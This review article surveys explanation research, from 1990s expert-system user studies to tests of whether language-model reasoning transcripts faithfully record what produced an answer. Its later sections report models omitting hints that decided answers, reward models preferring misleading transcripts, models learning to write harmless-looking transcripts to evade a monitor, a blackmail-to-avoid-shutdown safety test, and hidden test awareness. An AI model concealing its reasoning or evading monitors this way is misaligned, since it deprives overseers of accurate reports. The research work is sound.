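REX has a practical advantage over the systems that followed XPLAIN, because builders can add it to a program that already works. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues compare the two approaches in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) and report that developers had been slow to adopt the Explainable Expert Systems framework. Developers may find it onerous to write down the extra knowledge the framework needs, since a program can reason without it. Barzilay and colleagues also doubted that one person would often be an expert both in the subject and in communicating it.

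But REX repeats some of the expert system's work. After the expert system has diagnosed the dam's problem, REX has to find its own chain of causes from the readings to the diagnosis. Barzilay and colleagues point out that this reasoning is very similar to the expert system's own. Someone also has to give REX its knowledge of dams and keep it up to date. If engineers correct the expert system's rules about broken pipes but don't update REX, it will keep giving the old reason. XPLAIN avoided this problem by producing the code and the explanations from one source.

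Barzilay and colleagues tried a compromise in the Security Assistant, a program that advised software engineers on protecting computer systems. A communication specialist used a small collection of explanations for non-experts to design a second, simpler model of the subject for the explainer to use. The expert system filled in this model as it reasoned, so the explainer didn't have to reason about security again.

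The two models could be very different. The expert system's rules about prevention linked five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would disable the defence. The model for explanations linked only a defence and the damage it prevents. In one example, the program recommended security measures at a site because they would block illegal logins, which could lead to illegal access, then to direct changes to a set of data, and finally to its substitution. The explanation was simpler than the rules, as REX's would have been, but its content came from the program's actual run. This required builders to make the expert system record what the explainer needed, a step they could avoid with REX.

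Lacave and Diez found in 2004 that real applications seldom used the explanation methods researchers had developed, and that most expert systems at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

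## Experiments on which explanations users accept and use

Few of the researchers who built these explanation programs tested them properly on users. Other researchers began running controlled experiments around 1990, often with auditors or other professionals. They often used a simulated expert system, which let them vary the explanations while keeping the advice the same.

The experiments measured different things. An explanation can affect how strongly a person believes the advice, how good their decision is, or how much they learn. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) proposed a framework for experiments that separates how people use explanations, what they learn, what they perceive and what they decide.

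These effects can go in opposite directions. A vivid account of how bacteria multiply in thawed food might teach the householder with the freezer in a frosty garage something true, but also make them more confident in the wrong advice to throw the food away.

### Twenty auditors and six conclusions

The best-known comparison is Ye and Johnson's *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), which tested rule traces, justifications and strategic explanations on 20 practising auditors. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues describe the design in more detail in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). Ye and Johnson wrote six conclusions about a hypothetical medical products company to look like the output of an expert system. The auditors, who all had more than six years' experience, rated their belief in each conclusion before and after seeing an explanation.

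Suppose, for example, that the system concludes the company has set aside too little money for customers who won't pay. A trace would show that unpaid bills more than 90 days old have doubled, that the reserve has stayed the same, and that under one of the system's rules, this means the reserve is too low. A justification would add that customers who are three months late often can't pay at all. A strategic explanation might be that the system checks unpaid bills before stock because errors in unpaid bills tend to be larger.

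Ye and Johnson found that explanations made the advice more acceptable to auditors, and that justifications changed their attitudes most. According to Mueller and colleagues, the auditors preferred traces and justifications to strategic explanations, and spent more time on them. The auditors therefore had some use for traces, even though traces persuaded them less than justifications did. Their lack of interest in strategy is only weak evidence against NEOMYCIN, which was meant for students, because an auditor with six years' experience probably already has a strategy.

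This is direct evidence that justification is more persuasive than a trace, but it comes from only 20 people and one company's accounts, and it concerns only belief. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and can't readily be checked. In those fields it is also hardest to know whether the extra belief is deserved.

Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the research on explanation in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and concluded on theoretical grounds that explanations with adequate justification should lead to more trust, agreement and acceptance. They used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. In the freezer example, the claim is that the food has thawed, the data are the long power cut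 and the missing ice, and the warrant is Rule 2. A trace provides all three but not the backing, which is that heat leaks in from the room.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, Everett (1994) had 260 students use a simulated expert system that matched products to manufacturing processes. Whether the system gave justifications strongly affected most of the students' opinions of it, including how easy they thought it was to use. Justifications don't make a program easier to operate, so they probably worked partly by improving students' general impression of the system, which could just as easily lead people to accept bad advice.

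An explanation's influence also depends on whether it supports a reassuring conclusion or an alarming one. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment in which Swinney (1995) gave 41 professional auditors printouts from an expert system that judged whether a reserve for bad loans was large enough. The system's negative explanations influenced the auditors more than its positive ones, although Swinney had been concerned that a favourable explanation would make them less sceptical.

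### Fewer new mistakes in anaesthesia

Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, measured both what people decided and what they thought of the program. They used ALARM, a prototype that interpreted monitor readings during surgery. It was a belief network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, with 37 variables describing the heart and lungs. Their own program, INSITE, explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings supported a diagnosis, which conflicted with it, and the chains of reasoning that connected the findings to the diagnosis.

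Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each worked through ten written cases. For each case, they wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered the same questions again. Each participant had INSITE's explanations for half the cases and only ALARM's conclusions for the other half. An anaesthesiologist who hadn't worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct. This gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

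| After consulting ALARM, the participant... | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Had a larger share of wrong diagnoses than before | 6 | 0 |
| Had a smaller share of wrong diagnoses than before | 13 | 16 |
| Planned more confident actions | 19 | 31 |
| Planned less confident actions | 10 | 4 |
| Rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
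| Rated ALARM's model worse than "captures essence" | 14 | 24 |

The explanations mainly stopped people from adding new mistakes. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that changes in probability can be counterintuitive, and that people took these changes into account more readily once they understood them. Participants did not rate the explained advice as more helpful, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown the improvement in their diagnoses.

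The result is weaker than it first looks. Suermondt and Cooper report p-values of .03 for the first row and .01 for the second, which match a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would give about .06 and .03. Both tests also treat the 130 assessments as independent, although they come from only 13 people.

In the last row, people who saw the explanations were more likely to think ALARM's model was too simple, which would be unexpected if the explanations had merely persuaded them to favor the program. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference statistically significant, but its p-value is .10, above the usual limit of .05.

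The experiment also can't show whether the explanations helped participants tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Suermondt and Cooper chose cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, because they didn't want to mislead the participants, so anyone who simply agreed with the computer would have done well. They left open whether INSITE would help people reject wrong conclusions or give them false confidence in them.

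### Skill, uncertainty and deeper explanations

Other experiments suggest that the best explanation depends on the user and the task. Lamberti and Wallace (1990), in *Intelligent Interface Design*, ran a field study of employees who used an expert system to diagnose problems. They compared procedural presentations of the system's knowledge, which describe how to do something, with declarative ones, which state facts. They also varied the task's uncertainty and whether questions called for concrete or abstract knowledge, and measured speed, accuracy, confidence and satisfaction.

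Highly skilled employees were faster and more accurate overall, but the system improved less skilled employees' performance more. The less skilled were even faster than the highly skilled on questions that called for concrete knowledge, while the highly skilled did better on abstract ones. Lamberti and Wallace also found that skill and task uncertainty interacted, and concluded that people need a presentation that matches how they think about the problem. This suggests that no single format will suit everyone, but it doesn't show whether traces or justifications work better. A procedural presentation resembles a trace in some ways, but a declarative one isn't necessarily a justification, since it may state facts without giving the reason for any rule.

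Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003) came closer to testing justification in *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems*. Some participants could read "deep explanations" of the principles behind the system's recommendations, and others could not. Half of each group saw the system's rules in a hierarchy, and the other half saw the same information in a flat interface. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) classify the combination of deep explanations and the hierarchy as showing no effect on effectiveness, which includes the accuracy of people's decisions.

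Nunes and Jannach report that traces did better in a later experiment. Tan, Tan and Teo (2012) compared them with justifications and strategic explanations in a program that helped consumers decide what to buy. Traces did best on effectiveness and usefulness, and user satisfaction didn't differ among the three. Unlike an auditor assessing whether a reserve is adequate, a shopper can often judge directly whether a product suits them, so it may be enough to see which of their preferences led to the recommendation.

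### Who opens an explanation, and when

Gregor and Benbasat found that people want explanations mainly if something looks wrong to them, if they are trying to learn, or if they can't do their share of the problem-solving without some particular piece of information. This supports Gilbert's view that people ask for explanations when they are surprised. Participants who thought aloud while using a financial analysis system also asked for explanations mostly when its output seemed anomalous and they had trouble understanding it.

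Even then, people may not look at an explanation if reaching it takes too much effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend showing explanations automatically where this isn't too intrusive, or linking to them from the text, and making them specific to the case at hand. Everett found differences between explanations that appeared automatically and those students had to call up, and concluded that even one keystroke might affect whether people looked. Someone who never opens the justifications may also conclude that the system has none.

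*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online experiment on how the presentation of explanations affects trust in decision support. The researchers were surprised to find that many participants spent little time on the explanation and didn't always consider it in detail.

People may use explanations more when they have a real part in the work, as Woods wanted them to. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reports an experiment in which participants used more explanations when a problem required them to cooperate with the system. The effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully during an earlier guided session. Participants who used more explanations also solved problems better, though they may have been more diligent or capable to begin with.

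Novices and experts also use different explanations. In one experiment, 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff) used a fully working expert system to make a complex judgement about a company. While users were entering data, the system could explain how pieces of information were related (feedforward). It could also define its terms and, after making a recommendation, explain it (feedback).

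The junior staff used more feedforward explanations and definitions, while the senior staff used more feedback and explanations about procedure. This makes sense because a novice first has to understand the questions, as Swartout's users did when they asked what "stable" renal function meant. An expert already understands the questions and wants to check the answer.

Professionals who had explanations available were more likely to follow the system's recommendation. Among the senior staff, those who read more feedback explanations followed it more closely. They may have found good reasons in the explanations, or they may have read more when they already agreed. Either way, following the recommendation measures acceptance and doesn't show that the professionals made better decisions.

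Ye and Johnson's experienced auditors chose to spend time on traces, which doesn't fit the common view that only novices prefer them. *Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?* attributes that view to earlier work and instead proposes that both novices and experts want traces, but that novices prefer a full version and experts prefer the gist. This was a hypothesis for an experiment with a smartphone app for assessing wounds, not a result, but the auditors' behavior makes it plausible.

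### How far justification beats the trace

The studies that bear most directly on the designers' claims compared different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Johnson | Trace, justification and strategy | Belief in the advice |
| Everett | Different explanation contents, automatic or on request | Opinions of the system, learning |
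| Suermondt and Cooper | Explanations or none | Decision quality, confidence, opinions |
| Lamberti and Wallace | Procedural or declarative presentation | Speed and accuracy, confidence, satisfaction |
| Nakatsu and Benbasat | Deep explanations or none, hierarchy or flat interface | Problem-solving performance |
| Experiment with insolvency professionals | Explanations or none | Following the advice |

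Ye and Johnson's result and Everett's both support the claim that justification persuades people better than a trace, but neither shows that justification leads to better decisions. Nakatsu and Benbasat's neutral result and the consumer experiment in which the trace did better are evidence against any general claim that justification improves decisions, although neither is decisive.

The evidence on learning is even thinner, and it partly favours the trace. Everett found that traces promoted "duplication", roughly the ability to reproduce what the system does, while justifications promoted "ratification", roughly acceptance of its conclusions. This makes sense for a student who wants to copy the system's method. But Clancey worried that students would copy a rule without knowing when to break it, and reproducing the system's steps doesn't test whether they know. Nunes and Jannach reviewed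 217 publications on explanation and found only two user studies of learning. One, on training power plant operators, had a positive result, and the other, on junior accountants, found no effect.

These experiments don't provide separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, so they can't be used to calculate the d′ that Woods's approach calls for. Two later studies in Nunes and Jannach's review give some idea of what happens when a system is unreliable. Ehrlich and colleagues at first found no overall effect of explanations. A closer analysis showed that explanations helped people when the system offered the correct recommendation, but not when it was missing.

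Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied people working with a robot that explained its decisions by reporting its sensor data and its confidence. The explanations helped people make better decisions when the robot's ability was low, but had no effect when it was high. They may have helped because they showed people when the robot had low confidence or poor sensor data, and so when to be careful. An argument for a wrong recommendation may not include such a warning.

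With a small change, Ye and Johnson's design could test the designers' claim. The researchers could make three of the six conclusions wrong and randomly assign each auditor either traces or justifications. If justifications raised belief in the correct conclusions and lowered it in the wrong ones, they would help auditors in the way Clancey and Swartout hoped. If they raised belief in all six, they would persuade auditors without helping them judge which conclusions were correct.

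## Language-model reasoning transcripts: do they record what produced the answer?

MYCIN's rule trace was accurate because the program printed the rules it had run, but a language model has no such rules to print. It turns text into lists of numbers and calculates the next word from them, using methods it learned in training that no engineer wrote down. Nothing in the model's design ensures that the reasons in its transcript are the ones that produced the answer, so researchers have to test whether they are.

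Training doesn't ensure that a transcript records what produced the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025) that developers typically have a model write a transcript and an answer, then check only the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write transcripts like those that ended in correct answers, even when their steps were wrong. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw transcripts. Users may instead see a summary, which is one step further from the calculation.

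### Planting a hint

The most common test of whether a transcript records what produced the answer is to add something to the question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the transcript mentions it.

1. The researchers ask the question without a hint, and the model correctly answers Jupiter.
2. They ask it again, adding that an astronomy professor thinks the answer is Saturn.
3. If the model still answers Jupiter, they set the case aside, because the hint had no visible effect.
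4. If the answer changes to Saturn, they read the transcript. It passes if it acknowledges that the professor's opinion affected the answer. It fails if it argues only from how fast Saturn spins.
5. The score is the share of changed answers whose transcripts pass.

This is roughly the design of *CRoS* (2026), which uses another language model to read the transcripts. Other studies have also used hints that point to the right answer, but a wrong hint makes it easier to tell what caused the change. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions for a similar reason. With only four options, a model whose answer varies will sometimes land on the hinted one by chance, and then the hint had no influence that the transcript could include.

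Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their transcripts, the models justified the wrong answers without ever mentioning the position. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that this rules out the simple picture in which the question shapes the transcript and the transcript alone determines the answer, so some of the influence must have bypassed the text.

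*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports the best-known results, from tests using six types of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Transcripts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long transcript is not evidence that the model disclosed what influenced it. Training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often models acknowledged hints, then stopped helping. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

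Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, about 29%. The table compares these results with those of Chen and colleagues and those of Chua and Evans, whose study Barez and colleagues cite.

| Study | Model | Hints acknowledged |
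|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Young, lowest of 12 | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest of 12 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with quite different scores, so a score of this kind applies only to a model on a particular test. The score also depends on who or what reads the transcripts. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggested an answer, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

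Young also searched for key words that indicate a hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the transcripts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. A word search can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting that it decided the answer, so the first figure probably overestimates how often the transcripts admit this. The gap still matters to anyone who reads only the answer and its short explanation.

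Planted hints are artificial, but transcripts can also be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what produced the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

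### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transcript has to leave things out because it reduces a calculation spread across a whole network to a single sequence of words. They found that many transcripts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, over half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were given more computation while answering. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect how little the model wrote, or how few attempts it had.

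This is a fair objection to the label. By the same standard, MYCIN's answers were incomplete, since they cited one rule and left out the reason for its place in the order. But a transcript can report several real influences and still omit the one that would help a reader reject the answer, as happened in the hint test. Someone deciding whether to believe that Saturn has the shortest day would first want to know that the model had answered Jupiter until the question included a professor's opinion.

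An average score can also hide which hints go unmentioned. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, readers are more likely to learn of a misleading hint than the averages suggest, but will rarely learn that a correct answer came from a hint.

### Cutting and editing the transcript

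Another kind of test changes the transcript while keeping the question the same. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut transcripts short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, then checked whether the model still gave the same answer.

Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The transcript works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If a researcher changes the 13 to 16 and has the model continue from there, an answer of 33 means it used the written number, while an answer of 30 means it got the third side from somewhere else. Models sometimes depart from their written steps even when no one has edited them. A transcript may give the third side as 16, then add a side of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, although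 the model got the right one.

The results varied widely from task to task, and also with model size. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the finding that models could reach the correct answer even after researchers had stopped the transcript early or added errors. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and one with 13 billion scored higher on faithfulness than the smallest or the largest. This may be because the smallest models couldn't make good use of a transcript and the largest often didn't need one.

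A model may have used a step in its transcript even if editing that step leaves the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may reach a result by several routes at once, so that when one fails, another can still produce the answer. For example, a model might recall that the square root of 144 is 12, and also work it out from the line "144 = 12 × 12". Deleting the line wouldn't change the answer, even if the model uses the line when it is present. A changed answer can also be misleading, because the edited transcript may be unlike anything in the model's training data and may cause errors for that reason.

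The editing test also measures something different from the hint test. A transcript about Saturn's spin might affect the answer, so that the model would go back to Jupiter if someone deleted it, and still not mention the professor. Barez and colleagues call a transcript causal if changing it changes the answer, and point out that a causal transcript can still be unfaithful because of what it omits.

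### Carrying the one

Both tests compare what goes into a model with what comes out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the network, made up of "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others, and found two calculations running side by side:

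1. One works with rough sizes. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
2. The other works with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model has in effect memorised, as people memorise their tables.
3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but neither of the model's calculations used this method. The researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found that the model had used the same features as before. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that did not give it a description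 of its own method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models, all mid-sized, and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix.

The explanation is a good justification of 95, but like REX's account of the dam, it doesn't describe how the model produced the answer. The model gave it after the answer, so it is a reconstructive explanation and not a transcript. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those digits when it wrote the answer. The example therefore shows that a model can't be relied on to describe its own methods, and leaves open how often the working it writes beforehand has no effect on the answer.

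Barez and colleagues describe a case that comes closer to settling whether a transcript records what produced the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps, using invented arithmetic to get from a cosine of 0.8 to 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the answer came from the hint and that these steps had little effect on it.

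Such analyses also have limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They checked their findings by suppressing features in the original model and observing whether its output changed as predicted. This is good evidence that the mechanisms they found are real, but they published only the cases where the method worked.

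### The case against calling transcripts explanations

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful transcript. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced it. This standard doesn't require a line for every internal operation, but they doubt that current transcripts reliably meet it, because a network does many things at once and prose describes them one at a time. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise the 8 times table and do long division, all in parallel. A transcript would probably describe only one of these, most likely the long division.

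"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" raises concerns about how people use transcripts. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used transcripts treated them as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The paper supports continued use of transcripts for communication and for improving performance, but recommends that anyone who relies on one as an explanation verify separately that it had something to do with the answer.

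Kambhampati and colleagues go further and argue that people should stop looking for meaning in transcripts at all. Some of their evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples used logs from A*, a standard search algorithm, as transcripts. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every line of a model's transcript, which is hardly possible with pages of English. Valid logs were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The researchers then trained other models on logs swapped between mazes, so that each maze was paired with the log from a different one. These models found paths about as well as the first ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs. They conclude that a consistent pattern may help a model more than a meaningful one.

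Results from a model trained only on mazes may not apply to models that write English, so the group also trained general language models to answer questions, some with correct intermediate steps and some with incorrect ones. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. These experiments show that a transcript can improve an answer even when its content is false or irrelevant, but not that this is what usually happens when a large model works through a problem in words.

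Training can favour misleading transcripts over honest ones. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tests reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. Some of the responses were correct only because the prompt had leaked the answer, and their transcripts presented a derivation the model hadn't relied on. These transcripts often read more fluently than real working, and the reward models scored them higher. Among the mathematics responses that the reward models accepted, accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher than average faithfulness, and for code the gap was about 7 points. Baker and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found a related problem when developers used a monitor's reading of the transcript as part of the reward. Models learned to write harmless-looking transcripts while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. Training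 a model to write transcripts that please a reader may therefore make them record less of what produced the answer.

### When the model needs the text

Much of the evidence against transcripts comes from tasks that a model can do without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without written working, and a model doesn't need any to copy a professor's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, citing Emmons and colleagues (2025) and a 2025 report by Sydney Von Arx for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

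Suppose a model can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in the computation that produces a single word, so it writes out the partial products and then adds them up. If someone alters a digit in one of the partial products, the final answer should change to match. A reader who finds a mistake in the working then has a reason to reject the answer, much as an expert could with MYCIN's trace. The model may still do each small multiplication in a way the text doesn't describe, but it used the intermediate results it wrote down.

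This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that transcripts play no part in producing answers, and it explains why a low score on hints may be weak evidence about long calculations. Its first weakness is that a model may need to write something even if the text is meaningless. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could write rows of dots before answering, which let them do more computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites Levy and colleagues, who regard a transcript as the model's external memory more than as a message to a reader, and Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A single transcript may therefore contain working that the model needs, followed by a lot of unnecessary text.

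The other weakness is that better models need less text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's transcripts less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning less useful for catching problems. A newer model may not need to write out its reasoning on a problem that a 2025 model could solve only that way. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same problem with no room to write. If it fails, it needed the text, or at least the extra computation that writing allows. If it succeeds, the transcript could still be accurate, but the model's need for the text is no longer a reason to think so.

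### Reading the internal activity instead

A model's internal activity is a complete record of its calculation, as MYCIN's history tree was of its goals and rules, but it consists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate it. They start with three copies of the same model:

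1. The first copy processes some text as usual, and the researchers record its internal activity at one point as a list of numbers.
2. The second receives only this list and writes a description of it in English.
3. The third receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list.
4. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the score. Training on this score improves the second and third copies together.

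The method can be used even though nobody knows the correct description, because a description unrelated to the activity should be useless for reconstructing it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translations of a model's internal activity sometimes showed signs that it knew it was being tested when its transcript showed none. In one safety test, a Claude model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs the model declined and its transcript gave no hint that it had recognised a test, but the translation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of whether the model would do damage while writing code, the translations showed signs of such awareness 16% of the time, and the transcripts never did. The figure for the translations was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems,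 but under 1% in ordinary conversations. The low figure for ordinary conversations is reassuring, because a translator prone to mentioning tests regardless of its input would presumably have mentioned them there too.

The translations can still be wrong. One claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly reward translations for being faithful. A false detail may remain if most of the translation is informative enough to reconstruct the activity. An invented motive is much harder to check than an invented phrase, which anyone can look for in the original text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

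In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive. Auditors who could use the translations, but not the model's training data, identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors who had other tools. This is a clear improvement, but the great majority of attempts still failed. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) for each point of activity it describes. At 300 tokens per point, translating the activity behind a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens.

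By December 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic had stopped focusing on explaining models completely, which had proved difficult, and thought translation into text was more tractable. Anthropic was already basing monitors for deployed models on such tools, but the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

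## What people gain from reading a transcript or questioning the model

MYCIN's trace was accurate but gave doctors little help with their own questions. A transcript that reported everything behind a language model's answer might be just as unhelpful. Since 2025, several groups have given people transcripts, summaries or a chance to question the model, and measured what people could then do.

### Guessing which sentence mattered

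When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN looked up and printed the rule that had led to its question. A transcript shows only a sequence of sentences, so readers have to infer which earlier sentences the model used to produce each later one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people do this.

In one study, researchers took 30 transcripts in which two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, correctly solved 15 school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. They then gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a later sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. As a hint, the question showed how the later sentence would begin if the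 correct answer were deleted.

The readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. The best reader scored 48%. A technical education, familiarity with transcripts and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers agreed, their shared choice was right only 40% of the time.

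One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model goes on to something else when that remark is removed. Most people would probably choose the sentence that restates the problem, including the distance, but the model still writes the marked sentence without it, presumably because it can take the distance from the problem itself.

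The example also shows a weakness in the test. A reader who picks the restatement has a sensible idea of where the 60 came from. But deleting sentences shows what makes the model write a particular sentence next, and the cause can be wording that has no bearing on the answer. The low scores are good evidence that people can't tell how a transcript came to be written, but weaker evidence that they would misjudge whether its answer is right, because Levy and colleagues didn't ask them to judge that.

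### Good for the model, tiring for the reader

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared what helps a model with what people find clear. They trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of worked example: DeepSeek-R1's raw transcripts, summaries of these in under 100 words, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and short algorithm-generated derivations known to be correct. Three of the four models did best when trained on the raw transcripts.

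The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The raw transcripts scored 3.46 for how easily people could follow each step, the summaries 4.54 and the algorithm's derivations 4.84, although the derivations were among the least useful for training. The raw transcripts were also the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.87 for the summaries.

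As with MYCIN's traces, one text doesn't suit every purpose. A transcript is the text a model produces while working out an answer, and the qualities that help the model don't necessarily make the text readable. Readability ratings measure how clear a text seems, and a clear text can still support a wrong answer.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but could rarely solve the problems, which came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answers. The other four also saw,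 respectively, the full transcript, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, and arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report separately how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, which the experimenters of the 1990s did not. The two rates let readers calculate d′, the measure of discrimination that Woods called for.

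| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the transcript | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Full transcript | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

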